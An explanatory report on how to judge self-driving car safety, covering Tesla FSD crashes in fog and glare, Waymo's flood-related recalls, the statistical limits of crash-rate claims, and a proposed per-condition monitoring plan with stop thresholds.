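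Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response confidential "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use them. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more deaths in federal filings in November, but redactions limit what the public can learn. Knowing that a system was engaged doesn't establish that it caused the crash or that visibility was poor.

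### Why nine crashes don't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the distance driven in the same conditions. If drivers used FSD for 4 billion miles over the period, and 0.5% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, the nine crashes happened over 20 million miles, or one every 2.2 million. If the share was 5%, there was one every 22 million. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not resolve this tenfold difference.

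The number of crashes is uncertain too. Some may go unreported, and the count depends on which crashes are attributed to FSD. In 2024, NHTSA counted a crash if FSD had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and in 2026 it shortened this to 15 seconds. Chance also matters with only nine crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run average over the same amount of driving is about 4 to 17 crashes.

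With driver assistance, a crash rate measures the driver and the software together. If drivers catch 99 failures out of 100, nine crashes mean about 900 failures. An investigator judging the software also has to count the times the driver took over.

A maker could estimate the missing mileage at fairly low cost by picking 10,000 minutes of driving at random from its fleet and having people label the visibility in each. If 100 of them showed fog, about 1% of driving time was in fog, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The same sample could cover glare, rain and darkness. NHTSA may not need a crash rate to show that a defect exists, since a clear mechanism and several matching crashes can be enough. But without a rate, the agency can't tell whether an update has made crashes in fog rarer.

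### Waymo's recall over flooded roads

A driverless car has no human driver to share the blame, so the company may find it harder to dispute a failure. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in 2026 after a creek swept away an empty robotaxi during a flood in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's recall report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads.

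The software had recognised the hazard, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), so it might have passed a test of perception alone. As in Tempe, the dangerous error was in how the system used that information.

Waymo acted much faster than Tesla did after its fatal crash. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps on 20 April, the day of the incident, and began the recall four days later. It could act this quickly partly because it owns every car. Fox Business also reports an estimated defect rate of 100%, meaning that every recalled car had the flawed software, not that a car would fail on every flooded road.

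The interim fix was incomplete, since another Waymo car stopped in deep water in Atlanta a month later. On 4 April, 16 days before the car was swept away, another empty Waymo had already been pulled from high water in San Antonio, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

Waymo has since recalled its whole fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles, over two faults unrelated to weather. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes cars that entered closed freeway lanes and cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Fixing either fault could change how the cars behave in rain, so Waymo would need to repeat its bad-weather tests.

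### What fleet safety figures leave out

Waymo's data cover more than 170 million driverless miles and, according to the Los Angeles Times, show that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. This result is encouraging, but it combines all weather and light conditions.

Like the EU's overall risk, such an average can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose human drivers were equally safe in all conditions and a fleet drove 1% of its miles on rainy nights. If the fleet were 2.7 times as dangerous as humans on those nights and 20 times safer the rest of the time, it would still be 13 times safer overall. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are this bad in rain, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out. Waymo also pauses service in some storms while people keep driving, so a fair comparison has to leave those storms out of the human figures.

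The figure is also weak evidence about deaths. At the 2025 American rate, human drivers would be expected to kill about 0.35 pedestrians in 170 million miles. A ratio of 13 to 1 must therefore come mainly from less serious crashes, which are more common.

Tesla says that FSD is seven to ten times safer than human drivers, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Safety Math Draws Senate Demand for NHTSA Review* (2026), but cars using FSD also have a human driver, so the figure does not measure the software alone. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal called the analysis "weak and misleading" and asked NHTSA whether it had ever checked the claim. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), they point out that Tesla's automated reporting receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing.

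A safety report would be more useful if it gave the miles driven, the number of crashes by severity and the human crash rate for each condition. Many of the crash counts would be zero or close to it, but readers could at least see where there is little evidence.

### A monitoring plan for the example car

For the driverless city car, the maker should record the following on every trip:

- the software version, speed and location
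- the rain, visibility, light and state of the cameras, minute by minute, checked against weather stations where possible
- for each pedestrian, the distance at which the tracker accepted her and any later loss of the track
- when visibility fell, when the car noticed, and when it slowed down or stopped
- every instance of hard braking and every crash, with at least 30 seconds of sensor data beforehand

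The minute-by-minute record supplies the mileage for each condition. The car should keep crash data in protected memory on board, so that the data are not lost if the radio link fails.

The log won't contain pedestrians the car never detected. Software can find some of the misses by searching earlier frames, because a pedestrian the tracker first accepts at 10 metres was often visible before then. To find the rest, people have to review a random sample of recordings, preferably with infrared footage as an independent check.

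The maker should then track a few rates separately for each combination of conditions. The limits here are illustrative and build on the model requirement, which allows 1% of pedestrians to be detected late or missed.

| What to watch | Investigate | Stop driving in that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found late or not at all | 3 in the last 300 | 5 in the last 300 |
| Hard braking without cause | more than 1 per 1,000 km | more than 3 per 1,000 km |
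| Spells of poor visibility noticed late or not at all | 1 in the last 60 | 3 in the last 60 |
| Hitting a pedestrian, or driving outside the operational design domain without noticing | not applicable | 1 event |

If encounters are independent, a car that misses 3% of pedestrians has about a 95% chance of reaching five misses in 300 encounters. A car that misses 0.2% would reach five about once in 2,500 checks. Across all 180 combinations, that is roughly one needless restriction every 14 rounds of checks, which seems acceptable. The lower limit of three misses would lead to about four needless investigations per round.

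The last row does not depend on statistics. If Waymo had treated one car in deep water as enough reason to keep its fleet away from roads that might flood, the restriction would have begun on 4 April.

This plan would detect poor performance sooner than it could confirm good performance. Under the earlier assumptions about heavy rain at night, a hundred cars in one city would meet 300 pedestrians in such rain in about 25 days. Five misses would be enough to stop the service in that weather, but a clean record would prove little because it would cover only about three storms.

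After changing the software, the maker should replay the recordings of the failure through both the old and new versions, then do the same with all its stored recordings from the same condition. Suppose these recordings contain 3,000 pedestrians, and the new version finds 15 that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one found. The new version finds five more overall, but engineers still need to look at each of the 10 it missed, since they may share a new fault. Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three out of nine crashes. After a result like that, engineers should go back to the other six.

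Replay is only an open-loop test, so the maker next tests the update in simulation and on a track with a dummy. It can then release the update to a small part of the fleet while keeping the restriction in place.

To lift the restriction, the maker needs new evidence from the restricted weather. Its driverless cars no longer collect this, so it has to send out cars with trained safety drivers whenever it rains hard at night. It again needs at least 299 encounters without a late detection, spread over 59 storms. In a city with 22 hours of such rain a year, in half-hour spells, that many storms would take about 16 months, so the maker would do better to test in several cities at once.
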